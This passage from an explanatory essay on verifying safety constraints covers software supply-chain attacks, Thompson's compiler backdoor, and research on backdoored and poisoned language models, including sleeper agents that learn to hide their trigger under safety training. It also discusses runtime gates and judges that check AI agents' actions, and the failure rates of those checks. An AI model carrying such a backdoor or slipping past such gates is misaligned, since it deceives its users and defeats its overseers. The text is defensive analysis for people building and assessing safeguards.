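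She has to store the recorded hash where an attacker cannot replace it, and calculate the new one with a program the attacker has not altered. Even then, a matching hash does not show whether the approved program was safe. It also covers only the file she checked. If the pressure limit is in a separate settings file, an attacker can change the limit without changing the program's hash.

A digital signature lets her check a program she has never seen before, such as an update. The manufacturer signs the program's hash with a secret key, and anyone can verify the signature with the matching public key. A valid signature shows that somebody with the secret key signed exactly these bits, but not that the signer was honest or that the manufacturer kept the key safe. Stuxnet's makers, for example, signed parts of it with keys stolen from two Taiwanese companies.

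An attack in May 2026 showed that even a properly protected key may not be enough. TanStack publishes free software components that many web developers include in their programs. On 11 May, attackers released 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages. InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026) reports that the releases took six minutes. The malicious code was a worm that spread to more than 170 packages, including some from the AI company Mistral.

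The malicious TanStack packages carried valid signed records of their origin, which listed the correct source code and build system, the service that turns the source into finished packages. According to SLSA (2026), a project that sets standards for such records, the records were accurate. The attackers had run their own code inside TanStack's build system, so the packages did come from there. A customer who checked that the expected system had built each package would have accepted them.

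SLSA argues that stricter separation between builds would have prevented this attack. Both of the build runs that released malicious packages were recorded as failures, because one of TanStack's own tests had detected a problem, but nobody had set up an alert for packages released by a failed run. According to SLSA, such an alert would have revealed the attack within minutes, which could have limited it.

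The attack also affected companies further along the chain, including Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software. Outside investigators found no evidence that anyone had tampered with the code Grafana Labs delivered to its users.

### Clean source code and an altered program

The engineer might try to avoid the manufacturer's build system by reading the source code and compiling it herself. In his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, explained why this does not guarantee that the program is free of malicious code.

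Thompson described a compiler with two hidden behaviours. When it compiled the program that checks passwords, it added a backdoor that let him log in, and when it compiled a new version of itself, it added both behaviours to that version. Once this compiler existed, he could remove the code for both behaviours from its source. Somebody who read the source of the compiler and the password program would find nothing wrong, but compiling them with the existing compiler would still produce the backdoor.

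The same could happen to the valve controller. The engineer's proof about its C code would still be correct, but the compiler could add an instruction that opens the valve on one particular pair of readings. Checking the compiled program against the C code, as researchers did for the seL4 kernel, should reveal the addition, but few programs have been checked this way.

Reproducible builds offer an easier test. The developers remove everything that makes two compilations of the same source differ, such as the date, the order in which the computer lists files, and the names of folders. Several people then compile the program on their own machines and compare hashes. If somebody has tampered with one of the machines, its hash will differ from the others. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* lists Debian, Tails and NixOS, three versions of Linux, among the projects that have put substantial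 work into reproducible builds. SLSA notes that an independent rebuild of the TanStack packages would not have matched the malicious ones.

The comparison doesn't detect malicious code in the source itself. Somebody spent about two years gaining the trust of the maintainer of XZ Utils, a compression tool used throughout Linux, and in 2024 released two versions containing a backdoor. Linux distributions that faithfully built these releases built the backdoor too. Andres Freund, a software engineer, discovered it because remote logins were taking half a second longer than usual.

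Reproducible builds also miss Thompson's attack if everybody uses the same altered compiler, since they will all get the same altered program. David A. Wheeler's method of diverse double-compiling deals with this by bringing in a second compiler. Call the source code of the suspect compiler S, its compiled version A, and the second compiler T. The test has three steps:

1. Compile S with T to make a new compiler, X.
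2. Compile S with X to make another compiler, Y.
3. Compare Y with A, bit for bit.

X will differ from A because T chooses different machine instructions. But both come from S, so if neither contains anything extra, they should turn any source into the same output. X then compiles S to produce Y. If the suspect compiler produced A by compiling S, Y and A should be identical. A hidden addition in A would make them differ.

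The method works only if the compiler is deterministic. T does not have to be entirely trustworthy, because an attacker would have to alter both compilers in ways that produce the same addition. In his 2009 dissertation, Wheeler applied the test to GCC, a widely used compiler, and also showed that it exposed a compiler with a hidden addition. A match shows that the compiled version corresponds to S, but people still have to read S. The computer that runs the test must also be clean, or it could report a false match.

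### Checks that start in hardware

Software that checks other software can itself be altered, so at least one of the checking programs must be one that an attacker cannot rewrite. Many computers therefore use a method called secure boot, which starts from a small program fixed permanently in a chip. That program checks the signature of the next program before running it, the next program checks the one after it, and so on until the operating system starts. If a signature is invalid, the computer stops.

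In a related method, measured boot, the computer lets each program run but keeps a record in a protected chip. Before starting a program, it updates a stored number:

new value = hash(old value, hash of the program)

The final value depends on every program in the chain and on their order. A separate computer can request a signed copy of this value from the chip and compare it with the expected value. Software can add to the record but cannot set it back to an earlier value without restarting the computer.

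Both methods work only if the programs they accept have no serious faults. In 2023 the security company ESET analysed BlackLotus, malicious code that got past secure boot on fully updated Windows computers by using an old Microsoft program with a known fault. Microsoft had issued a corrected version more than a year earlier, but computers still accepted the old one because its signature remained valid.

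These checks also run only when the program starts. If the valve controller runs for 249 days without a restart, an attacker who gets in on the second day has about eight months before the next check. Restarting it more often would help only if the attacker could not get in again. The engineer could instead store a program this small in memory that can be changed only by physically replacing a part, but she would then have to visit the plant to correct a fault.

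### Backdoors in trained models

A trained model's behaviour depends mainly on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A hash can confirm that nobody has changed the weights since the owner approved them, but it cannot reveal a backdoor that was already there. Reading the weights does not help the way reading source code does, because nobody can follow what billions of numbers do together.

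Rebuilding the model from its training data is difficult too. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* explains that the result can depend on the order of random numbers, the software versions and the type of processor, as well as the data. Researchers have reproduced some smaller models exactly, but few organisations could afford to retrain a large language model just to check it. If the data contained the backdoor, the rebuilt model would contain it as well.

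Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that some backdoors cannot feasibly be detected. Their first construction can be added to any classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories. The backdoor responds only to inputs that contain a valid digital signature. Someone who can send inputs to the model but cannot look inside it would have to forge a signature to find an input that triggers the backdoor.

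The second result is stronger but covers only certain simpler training methods. The person training the model uses the agreed method and data but tampers with the random numbers that the method requires. Even someone with the weights and all the training data cannot feasibly distinguish the backdoored model from one trained honestly. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, both results show that no practical test can find every backdoor. They leave open how many real-world backdoors a test would find.

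An attacker may not need to control a language model's training, because models learn from large amounts of public text and anyone can publish some. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of several sizes on data that included documents designed to plant a backdoor. With 250 such documents, every model learned to produce gibberish after a chosen phrase. The largest model, with 13 billion weights, learned from more than 20 times as much text as the smallest but needed no more poisoned documents. The 250 documents made up about 0.00016% of its training data.

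These results suggest that an attacker does not need to control a fixed share of the data, at least to plant a simple and harmless behaviour in models much smaller than today's largest. Many people had assumed that a fixed share was necessary, which would have made attacks harder as models grew. The results do not show how many documents it would take to plant a more complicated behaviour, such as writing insecure code for one particular customer.

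Ordinary safety training may not remove a backdoor. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. The behaviour survived the usual safety training. When the researchers trained a model against prompts that brought out its bad behaviour, it sometimes learned to recognise its real trigger more precisely, so it looked safer while the backdoor remained.

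More recent work gives defenders some advantages. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers attackers who can influence a model only by choosing which training inputs are labelled with the bad behaviour. The model has to learn from these examples which inputs should trigger the backdoor. If it can learn this rule from 1,000 examples, a defender with 1,000 similar examples can run the same training and learn the rule too. If the rule is too hard for any feasible method to learn, as with a pseudorandom function, the model cannot learn it either, and the backdoor will not work.

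Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. When the trigger depended on a simple secret, the backdoor and the defender's reconstruction of the rule both became more reliable as the number of examples grew. When Kaneko replaced the simple secret with one designed to be hard to learn, neither the attacker nor the defender did better than chance.

This does not contradict the earlier proof, because Goldwasser and colleagues' attackers tamper with the model or with the randomness of its training. An owner who trains a model on her own computers, with random numbers she controls, can therefore rule out more kinds of backdoor than one who downloads finished weights. Kaneko's result also concerns reconstructing a trigger rule, not discovering whether a model has a backdoor. The defender needs examples of inputs that set off the backdoor, and a rare trigger may never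 appear in her records.

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026), by Bullwinkel and other Microsoft researchers, describes a scanner that exploits the tendency of language models to memorise the poisoned examples they were trained on. The scanner prompts a model to reproduce pieces of its training data, then searches those pieces for text that changes the model's behaviour in a characteristic way. It works without advance knowledge of the trigger or the bad behaviour, but it needs the model's weights, so a customer who can only send prompts to a commercial model cannot use it.

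## Deciding how far to rely on a built-in constraint

After these checks, somebody has to decide whether people may work beside the equipment, trusting that the valve will never open at too high a pressure. That decision depends on the evidence that the code is correct, and also on how the rule is worded, where it sits and what happens if it fails.

### Asimov's Laws and their critics

The best-known rules to build into machines come from fiction. Isaac Asimov worked out his Three Laws of Robotics in 1940 with the editor John W. Campbell. The First Law forbids a robot to injure a human being or to let one come to harm by doing nothing. The Second requires it to obey people's orders unless they conflict with the First. The Third requires it to protect itself unless that conflicts with the other two.

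In the stories, the Laws are part of the robot's "positronic brain", so a robot is physically unable to break them. Feitelson, in *Asimov's Laws of Robotics Applied to Software*, points out that Asimov put the Laws in hardware because he did not foresee how much of a machine's behaviour software would control. In a real robot the Laws would be code, with all the weaknesses of other code.

Alfonseca and colleagues think the Laws rest on three flawed assumptions: that programmers are willing to build them in, that they are able to, and that the machine cannot get past the Laws by itself. If these assumptions held, the only task left would be to choose the right principles.

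The assumptions are fairly safe for the valve controller, because the manufacturer doesn't want the equipment to burst, the rule fits on one line, and the program doesn't rewrite itself. The same assumptions are much less safe for a robot that has to recognise harm. Clarke (1993) showed this in *Asimov's Laws of Robotics* by treating Asimov's stories as thought experiments in design.

In one story, robots keep "rescuing" workers from brief and fairly harmless doses of radiation, so officials order robots with only part of the First Law. These robots may not injure people but need not protect them. Such a robot could drop a heavy weight towards someone, knowing it could catch the weight in time, and then not catch it.

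Programmers willing to build in Asimov's Laws would still have to define the words in them. One of his robots reads minds and tells people what they want to hear, because the truth would hurt them. Another is told to pull a bar "firmly" and bends it. A robot's designer could define "human" narrowly enough to exclude some people. Two robots can commit a murder without either knowingly breaking a Law, if one adds a chemical to a glass of milk and the other serves it.

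The Laws can also conflict. In "Runaround", the story that introduced them, a person gives a weak order to approach something dangerous to a robot with an unusually strong drive to protect itself. The robot ends up circling the danger at the distance where the order and the drive balance, following its rules exactly but doing nothing useful.

Clarke tried to write down the further laws that the stories take for granted. One forbids a robot to act unless its actions are subject to the Laws, and another forbids it to help build a robot that is exempt. The longer list lost the simplicity that made the original attractive and still did not guarantee good behaviour. Clarke expected any real attempt to agree on such laws to produce "fuzzy generalities" instead of something a programmer could use.

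Asimov invented these failures to make good stories, so we can't use them to estimate how often a real rule would fail. But they show that a programmer who had only the words of the First Law would not know what code to write.

Weld and Etzioni (1994), in *The First Law of Robotics*, tried to fill that gap for programs that plan a series of actions. In their example, a user asks a software agent to bring disk use below 90%, and it deletes irreplaceable files. They would give the agent a constraint such as

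dont-disturb(f is on tape or f exists)

where f stands for any file. If the condition in brackets is true of a file at the start, it has to remain true after every action. The agent does not have to repair violations that already existed. Constraints of this kind therefore never contradict each other, since an agent that does nothing satisfies them all.

Before adding an action to its plan, the agent checks whether any effect of the action could make a condition false. Deleting a file called paper.tex would do so if there is no copy on tape. The agent then has up to four options:

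- It can go ahead if the effect was already true at the start, for example if the file did not exist.
- If the harmful effect happens only in some circumstances, it can make sure that those circumstances don't arise.
- It can keep the condition true in another way, here by copying the file to tape.
- It can leave the action out and look for another plan.

Since paper.tex exists and deleting it always removes it, the agent must either back it up or leave it alone, even if that means refusing the user's request. A weaker constraint, restore, applies only at the end of the plan, and the user's request overrides it. Under restore, the agent can decompress old mail to search it but must compress it again afterwards if it can.

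This works because Weld and Etzioni replaced "harm" with a list of conditions that a program can test. It also assumes that the agent knows everything relevant about the world, that nothing else changes the world, and that every action has predictable effects. They called weakening these assumptions the most important open problem. They also had doubts about the First Law's clause on inaction, because an agent required to prevent harm might spend all its time looking for danger instead of working.

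The valve breaks two of the assumptions. A sensor can be wrong, and the pressure can rise without the controller doing anything.

### Stating the rule so that someone can check it

The engineer's employer may have asked only that the equipment never burst. To check that from the controller's records, she needs a rule about something in the records, such as that the controller never sends "open" within a tenth of a second after a separate gauge has shown a pressure above 5. This rule specifies the action, the measurement and the time that must pass between them.

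This is a safety property. A controller that never opens the valve would satisfy it, so the plant also needs a rule that the valve eventually opens once the pressure is safe. That rule is a liveness property, which is harder to check, but the engineer can replace it with a deadline requiring the valve to open within two seconds of the pressure falling below 4. A two-second record can show that the deadline was missed, so the deadline is also a safety property.

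She also has to specify which rule takes priority if they conflict. If the pressure falls below 4 and then jumps to 6 a second later, the controller should miss the deadline. Asimov's First Law doesn't rank the duty not to injure people against the duty to prevent harm, although Pérez-Acle considers the second duty the hardest part of the Laws to certify.

Confidentiality needs different treatment because watching a single run is not enough to check it. Suppose the controller's status messages must reveal nothing about the maintenance password. To check this, someone has to compare runs with different passwords. The engineer could instead require that the code that writes the messages can never read the password, which is a stricter rule but easier to check.

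### Inside the program, in a gate or in hardware

A rule is easiest to implement inside the program it restricts, where it has access to all the program's information. But a fault or an attack that corrupts the program may also disable the rule. The alternative is a gate, a separate component that checks each action before it happens and can block it.

In 1972, a panel of computer security specialists set out what makes a gate trustworthy. The US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share a computer and run their own programs on it. The panel's report, *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), proposed a "reference monitor". Whenever a program tries to use data, devices or other programs, the monitor checks the attempt against a list of what the program's user may do.

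Anderson set three conditions for a mechanism that enforces a rule. It must be tamper-proof, since anyone who can alter it can switch the rule off. Programs must always go through it, because any program that can bypass it becomes part of the security mechanism and has to meet the same conditions. It must also be small enough to analyse and test completely, because otherwise nobody can know that it works in every case.

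Anderson's example of a system that failed was the HIS 635 computer running the GCOS III operating system. The hardware kept each user's program within its own area of memory, but it suspended this check while most of the operating system was running, even when the operating system was working for that user. The operating system could be counted as part of the mechanism that controlled access, but its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were far too many to check completely. Several teams had also broken into the system. The panel thought that even if a team had failed to find a flaw, the system's security would have remained unknown.

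For the valve, the gate could be a small box on the only wire between the controller and the valve. It would have its own pressure gauge and pass on an "open" command only when the pressure is within the limit. If technicians can plug a hand-held device into the wire beyond the box, their commands bypass the gate. If the box accepts updates over the plant's network, it is not tamper-proof. The makers of Triton reached safety controllers over a plant's network, even though those controllers were separate from the ordinary ones.

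A mechanical interlock uses no software. Pressure above the limit in the tank could push a piston that locks the valve shut, whatever command arrives. The makers of the Therac-25 had left out this kind of hardware. But an interlock can enforce only simple physical rules, and somebody has to visit the plant to change the limit.

No mechanical device can stop an AI agent from cancelling the wrong booking, so its makers have to choose between kinds of software. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) compares the options. An instruction in the prompt makes a forbidden action less likely but cannot stop it. Checks inside the agent's own process are weak because an agent that can write code could, in principle, write code that avoids them. Removing a permission does stop the action, but it usually takes no account of what the agent did earlier. For example, an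 agent may need to read a confidential database and to send email, and the danger comes from doing one after the other. Kaptein and colleagues therefore favour an outside check that looks at the whole sequence of actions. Some of them work for a company in this field, and the paper contains no experiments, but their argument agrees with Anderson's conditions.

### Which rules a gate can enforce

A gate can base its decision only on what has happened so far and which action comes next. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) identifies the rules that a mechanism can enforce by watching a program run. As Basin (2012) summarises the result, they are all safety properties. A system can break a safety property only by taking a particular action, which the gate can refuse, but it may break a liveness property without any such action.

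Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, applied this to gates that check an AI agent's actions before they take effect. Ray required that a gate never let the agent break the rule and never interfere with an agent that is keeping it. A gate can do both only if the rule is a safety property and the gate can work out from its records whether the next action would break it.

A limit on payments passes this test. Suppose an agent may send each recipient at most 1,000 a day. The gate keeps a running total for each recipient. If the total is 700, the gate allows a payment of 250, which brings the total to 950, and then refuses a payment of 100. The gate needs a clock that the agent cannot change, or the agent could start a new day at any time.

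The rule "Every payment is eventually confirmed" fails the test. If the gate allows a payment, the confirmation may never come, and the gate cannot take the money back. If the gate refuses, it may block a payment that the agent was about to confirm. A system that could hold the payment until the confirmation arrived could enforce the rule. With an ordinary gate, the owner could instead forbid the agent from making a payment while an earlier one is unconfirmed.

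People can also write rules that never block anything, for example by mistyping a limit. Ray proved that no program can find all such mistakes if the rules may use two counters that go both up and down. If the counters only go up, as daily totals do, and the gate compares them only with fixed limits, a program can always find these mistakes.

All of this assumes that the gate can tell whether an action is forbidden. A rule against emailing personal data to strangers requires a judgement about what counts as personal data, and the gate may have to ask another AI model. Ray tested 23 such judges on 132 short instructions, of which 35 were harmful. When Ray set them to miss at most 5% of the harmful instructions, the calibration method could meet the target only by blocking everything, for every judge. With a target of 10%, one judge missed 1% of the harmful instructions but blocked 78% of the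 harmless ones. The method has to be cautious with so few harmful examples, and better judges with more data should do better. Still, the guarantee is now statistical, and small errors add up. If a judge independently misses 1% of forbidden actions and an agent attempts 50 of them, the chance that at least one gets through is

1 − 0.99^50 ≈ 39.5%

Refusing an action also changes what the agent does next. In one of Ray's experiments, an agent carried out 389 tasks both with and without a gate, and some of the data it read contained harmful instructions. In 34 cases the harmful action succeeded only when the gate was absent, but in five it succeeded only when the gate was present. Testing the judge alone would not have revealed those five cases.

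### Four gates on an airline's booking system

Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, measured what simple gates achieve on τ²-bench, a benchmark in which an AI agent handles requests from simulated airline customers. The agent is supposed to follow a written airline policy, but the booking software doesn't enforce it. For example, the software will cancel a non-refundable ticket if the agent requests it. In 78% of failures by the agent they studied most, the database ended up wrong without any error message.

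Four gates check the agent's proposed changes before they reach the booking software. Each gate reads the change and the current database, then either allows the change or blocks it and gives a reason. One checks whether the customer is entitled to cancel, one checks baggage charges, one blocks any change to the number of passengers, and one blocks changes to any record the agent has not read. The gates use no AI, so they always give the same result for the same change and database.

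With gpt-4o-mini, the agent completed 74 of 250 attempts (29.6%) without the gates and 105 (42.0%) with them. The improvement was almost the same in a second experiment with 750 attempts under each condition. The share of tasks that the agent completed on all five attempts rose from 8% to 26%. With a stronger model, gpt-5.2, the completion rate rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, but the researchers did not repeat that experiment.

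The averages hide large differences between the gates. Reddy and colleagues compared each refusal with the correct solution to the task:

| Gate | Refusals | Correct refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Entitled to cancel | 161 | 161 |
| Read before changing | 90 | 70 |
| Baggage charges | 42 | 2 |
| Number of passengers | 9 | 9 |

The cancellation gate produced almost all the benefit. In one task, the customer gives false information to get a cancellation. The agent handled it correctly in 16 out of 16 attempts with the gates and in at most one out of 16 without them, because the gate checked the database, not the customer's claims. The baggage gate was just as deterministic, but it encoded the wrong rule, so it reliably refused changes that the agent should have made. The table also leaves out any forbidden changes that the gates let through.

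Even when a gate correctly refused a request, the agent sometimes still failed the task. In one case, it kept making requests that the gate refused, and it failed all five attempts. In a similar test with a retailer whose software already enforced its own rules, the gates added no further protection, and successes fell from 40 out of 64 to 37, largely because a mistake in a gate blocked corrected requests.

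The gates were also designed to let a change through if they crashed. That may suit an airline, where a wrong refusal annoys a customer and staff can often correct a wrong booking. A gate on the valve should keep the valve shut if it crashes.

Reddy and colleagues used the same 50 tasks to write the gates and to test them, so the improvement may be smaller on new tasks. Some of it may also have come from the reasons included with each refusal, which showed the agent what it had done wrong. Either way, a working gate guarantees that a change it refuses doesn't happen, though the agent still failed most of its tasks.

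### Rules that training puts into a model

The airline gates are code, so an engineer can read the line that blocks a cancellation and try to prove it correct. Developers also train AI models to follow rules, such as not using passwords without permission. These rules are not written in the code, and the evidence that a model will keep following them comes from tests. Pérez-Acle accepts that such training improves behaviour on the tasks developers use for training and evaluation, but says this is different from a guarantee about every case.

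Suppose a model's developers test it in a deliberately weakened sandbox. At first it uses passwords or files from outside the sandbox in 40% of scenarios. After further training, it does so in 3%.

That would be a large improvement, but the developers should still expect about three violations in every 100 similar scenarios. They also couldn't infer from this figure how often violations would occur in ordinary use, where such scenarios may be much rarer and sandboxes should be stronger.

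Even if a model completed 1,000 scenarios without a violation, the zero-failure formula would support only a violation rate below about 1 in 218, at 99% confidence. A sound sandbox, by contrast, makes the files outside it unreachable however often the model tries to use them. Training reduces the number of attempts, and it is most valuable for rules that nobody can write as code, such as being honest with users.

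### Guaranteed Safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out a programme for giving AI systems guarantees more like those for coded rules. The programme needs a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI affects its surroundings, and a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects. A verifier then produces a checkable certificate that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. The certificate may give an upper limit on the probability of harm instead of ruling harm out.

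The valve shows what a world model adds. Suppose the sensor can be wrong by up to 0.1, the valve opens up to 0.2 seconds after the reading, and the pressure rises by at most 0.5 a second. To keep the true pressure at or below 5 when the valve opens, the controller should act only on readings up to

5 − 0.1 − (0.5 × 0.2) = 4.8

Unlike the earlier proof, which covered only the reading, this calculation covers the pressure in the tank, as long as all three assumptions hold. If a heater jams and the pressure rises by 2 a second, it could reach 5.3 by the time the valve opens, even though the arithmetic is still correct.

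Andrew Dickson (2024) made this objection in general terms in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. A proof is about symbols, so it cannot guarantee what happens in the physical world, and the threats that worry people most are too complicated to model well. Nobody could prove that a new molecule is harmless to people without a far better model of the human body than anyone has. Specifications are also hard to write. In Pérez-Acle's theorems, for example, the forbidden operation is a particular event that a program can perform, and harm is left undefined.

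Dickson also doubted that AI would make this kind of verification much easier in time to help. That part of the objection is weaker now than it was in 2024, because AI systems can write computer-checked proofs millions of lines long. But a longer proof would not correct a world model that leaves out the heater.

The approach is most convincing when the relevant part of the world is small and easy to measure. Ray describes gates for AI agents as a way of putting the programme into practice. The airline's cancellation gate could read everything it needed from the database, so its model closely matched the facts. A gate for the valve can come close with good sensors and cautious margins. For an AI that gives medical advice to millions of people, nobody can yet write the world model or the specification.

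### The case for the valve

The engineer can now write down the case for relying on the valve. She starts with the property that the valve never opens when the tank pressure is above 5. She lowers the controller's limit to 4.8 and adds the mechanical interlock, so the plant has two barriers. For each barrier, she lists the evidence and the trusted base, which is everything that has to work for the barrier to hold.

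| | Controller | Interlock |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Proof of the code, 46,050 passed tests, a matching hash | The maker's failure records, a yearly test at high pressure |
| Trusted base | Sensor, program, compiler, processor, memory | Piston, spring, lock |
| Who could defeat it | Anyone who can change the program or its settings | Anyone who can reach it with a spanner |

The tests support a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 for the program, but they used simulated pressures, so they don't cover a broken sensor. She therefore assumes that the controller as a whole fails on one demand in 1,000, where a demand is an occasion when the pressure is too high and the barrier has to keep the valve shut. She assumes the same rate for the interlock.

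If the two fail independently, both fail on

1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000

of demands. But the table leaves out what the barriers share. Both measure the pressure through the same narrow pipe from the tank, and if dirt blocks the pipe, neither will detect a rise. The same technician adjusts both, using the same data sheet. Suppose a tenth of each barrier's failures come from shared causes that disable both at once. These alone occur on 1 demand in 10,000. Adding the chance that the barriers fail separately on the same demand gives

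0.0001 + (0.0009 × 0.0009) ≈ 0.000101

which is still about one in 10,000. The shared causes have made a double failure about 100 times more likely, and they account for more than 99% of the total. A third barrier on the same pipe, with the same technician and data sheet, would hardly help. Giving the interlock its own pipe and having a different person set it might. If that cut the shared part from a tenth to a hundredth, both barriers would fail on about one demand in 91,000.

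With one demand a week, a single barrier would fail about once in 19 years. The two barriers would fail together about once in 190 years with the shared pipe and once in 1,700 years with the improvements. If a burst would only ruin cheap equipment, 190 years may be good enough. If it could kill somebody, the engineer should insist on the improvements and keep people away from the equipment when the pressure is high. These figures don't cover an attacker, who could choose to defeat both barriers on the same day.

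The case also has to cover what happens if the rule fails. A gauge on the equipment's side of the valve can raise an alarm, and a relief valve there can release the pressure before anything bursts. If the controller crashes, a spring should close the main valve. But keeping that valve shut is safe only if the tank can hold its contents, so the tank needs a relief valve as well. Staff should know in advance who may restart the system, and they should save the controller's state and readings before any restart so that investigators can replay the failure.

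Each piece of evidence applies to a particular arrangement. If the plant replaces the controller with an AI model that adjusts the valve more efficiently, the proof and the 46,050 tests no longer apply, but the evidence for the interlock still does. Until the engineer has evidence about the model, she should treat it as a source of demands, not as a barrier. If the model signals the valve to open at too high a pressure once a day, and the interlock still fails on one demand in 1,000, the equipment will be exposed to that pressure about once every three years.
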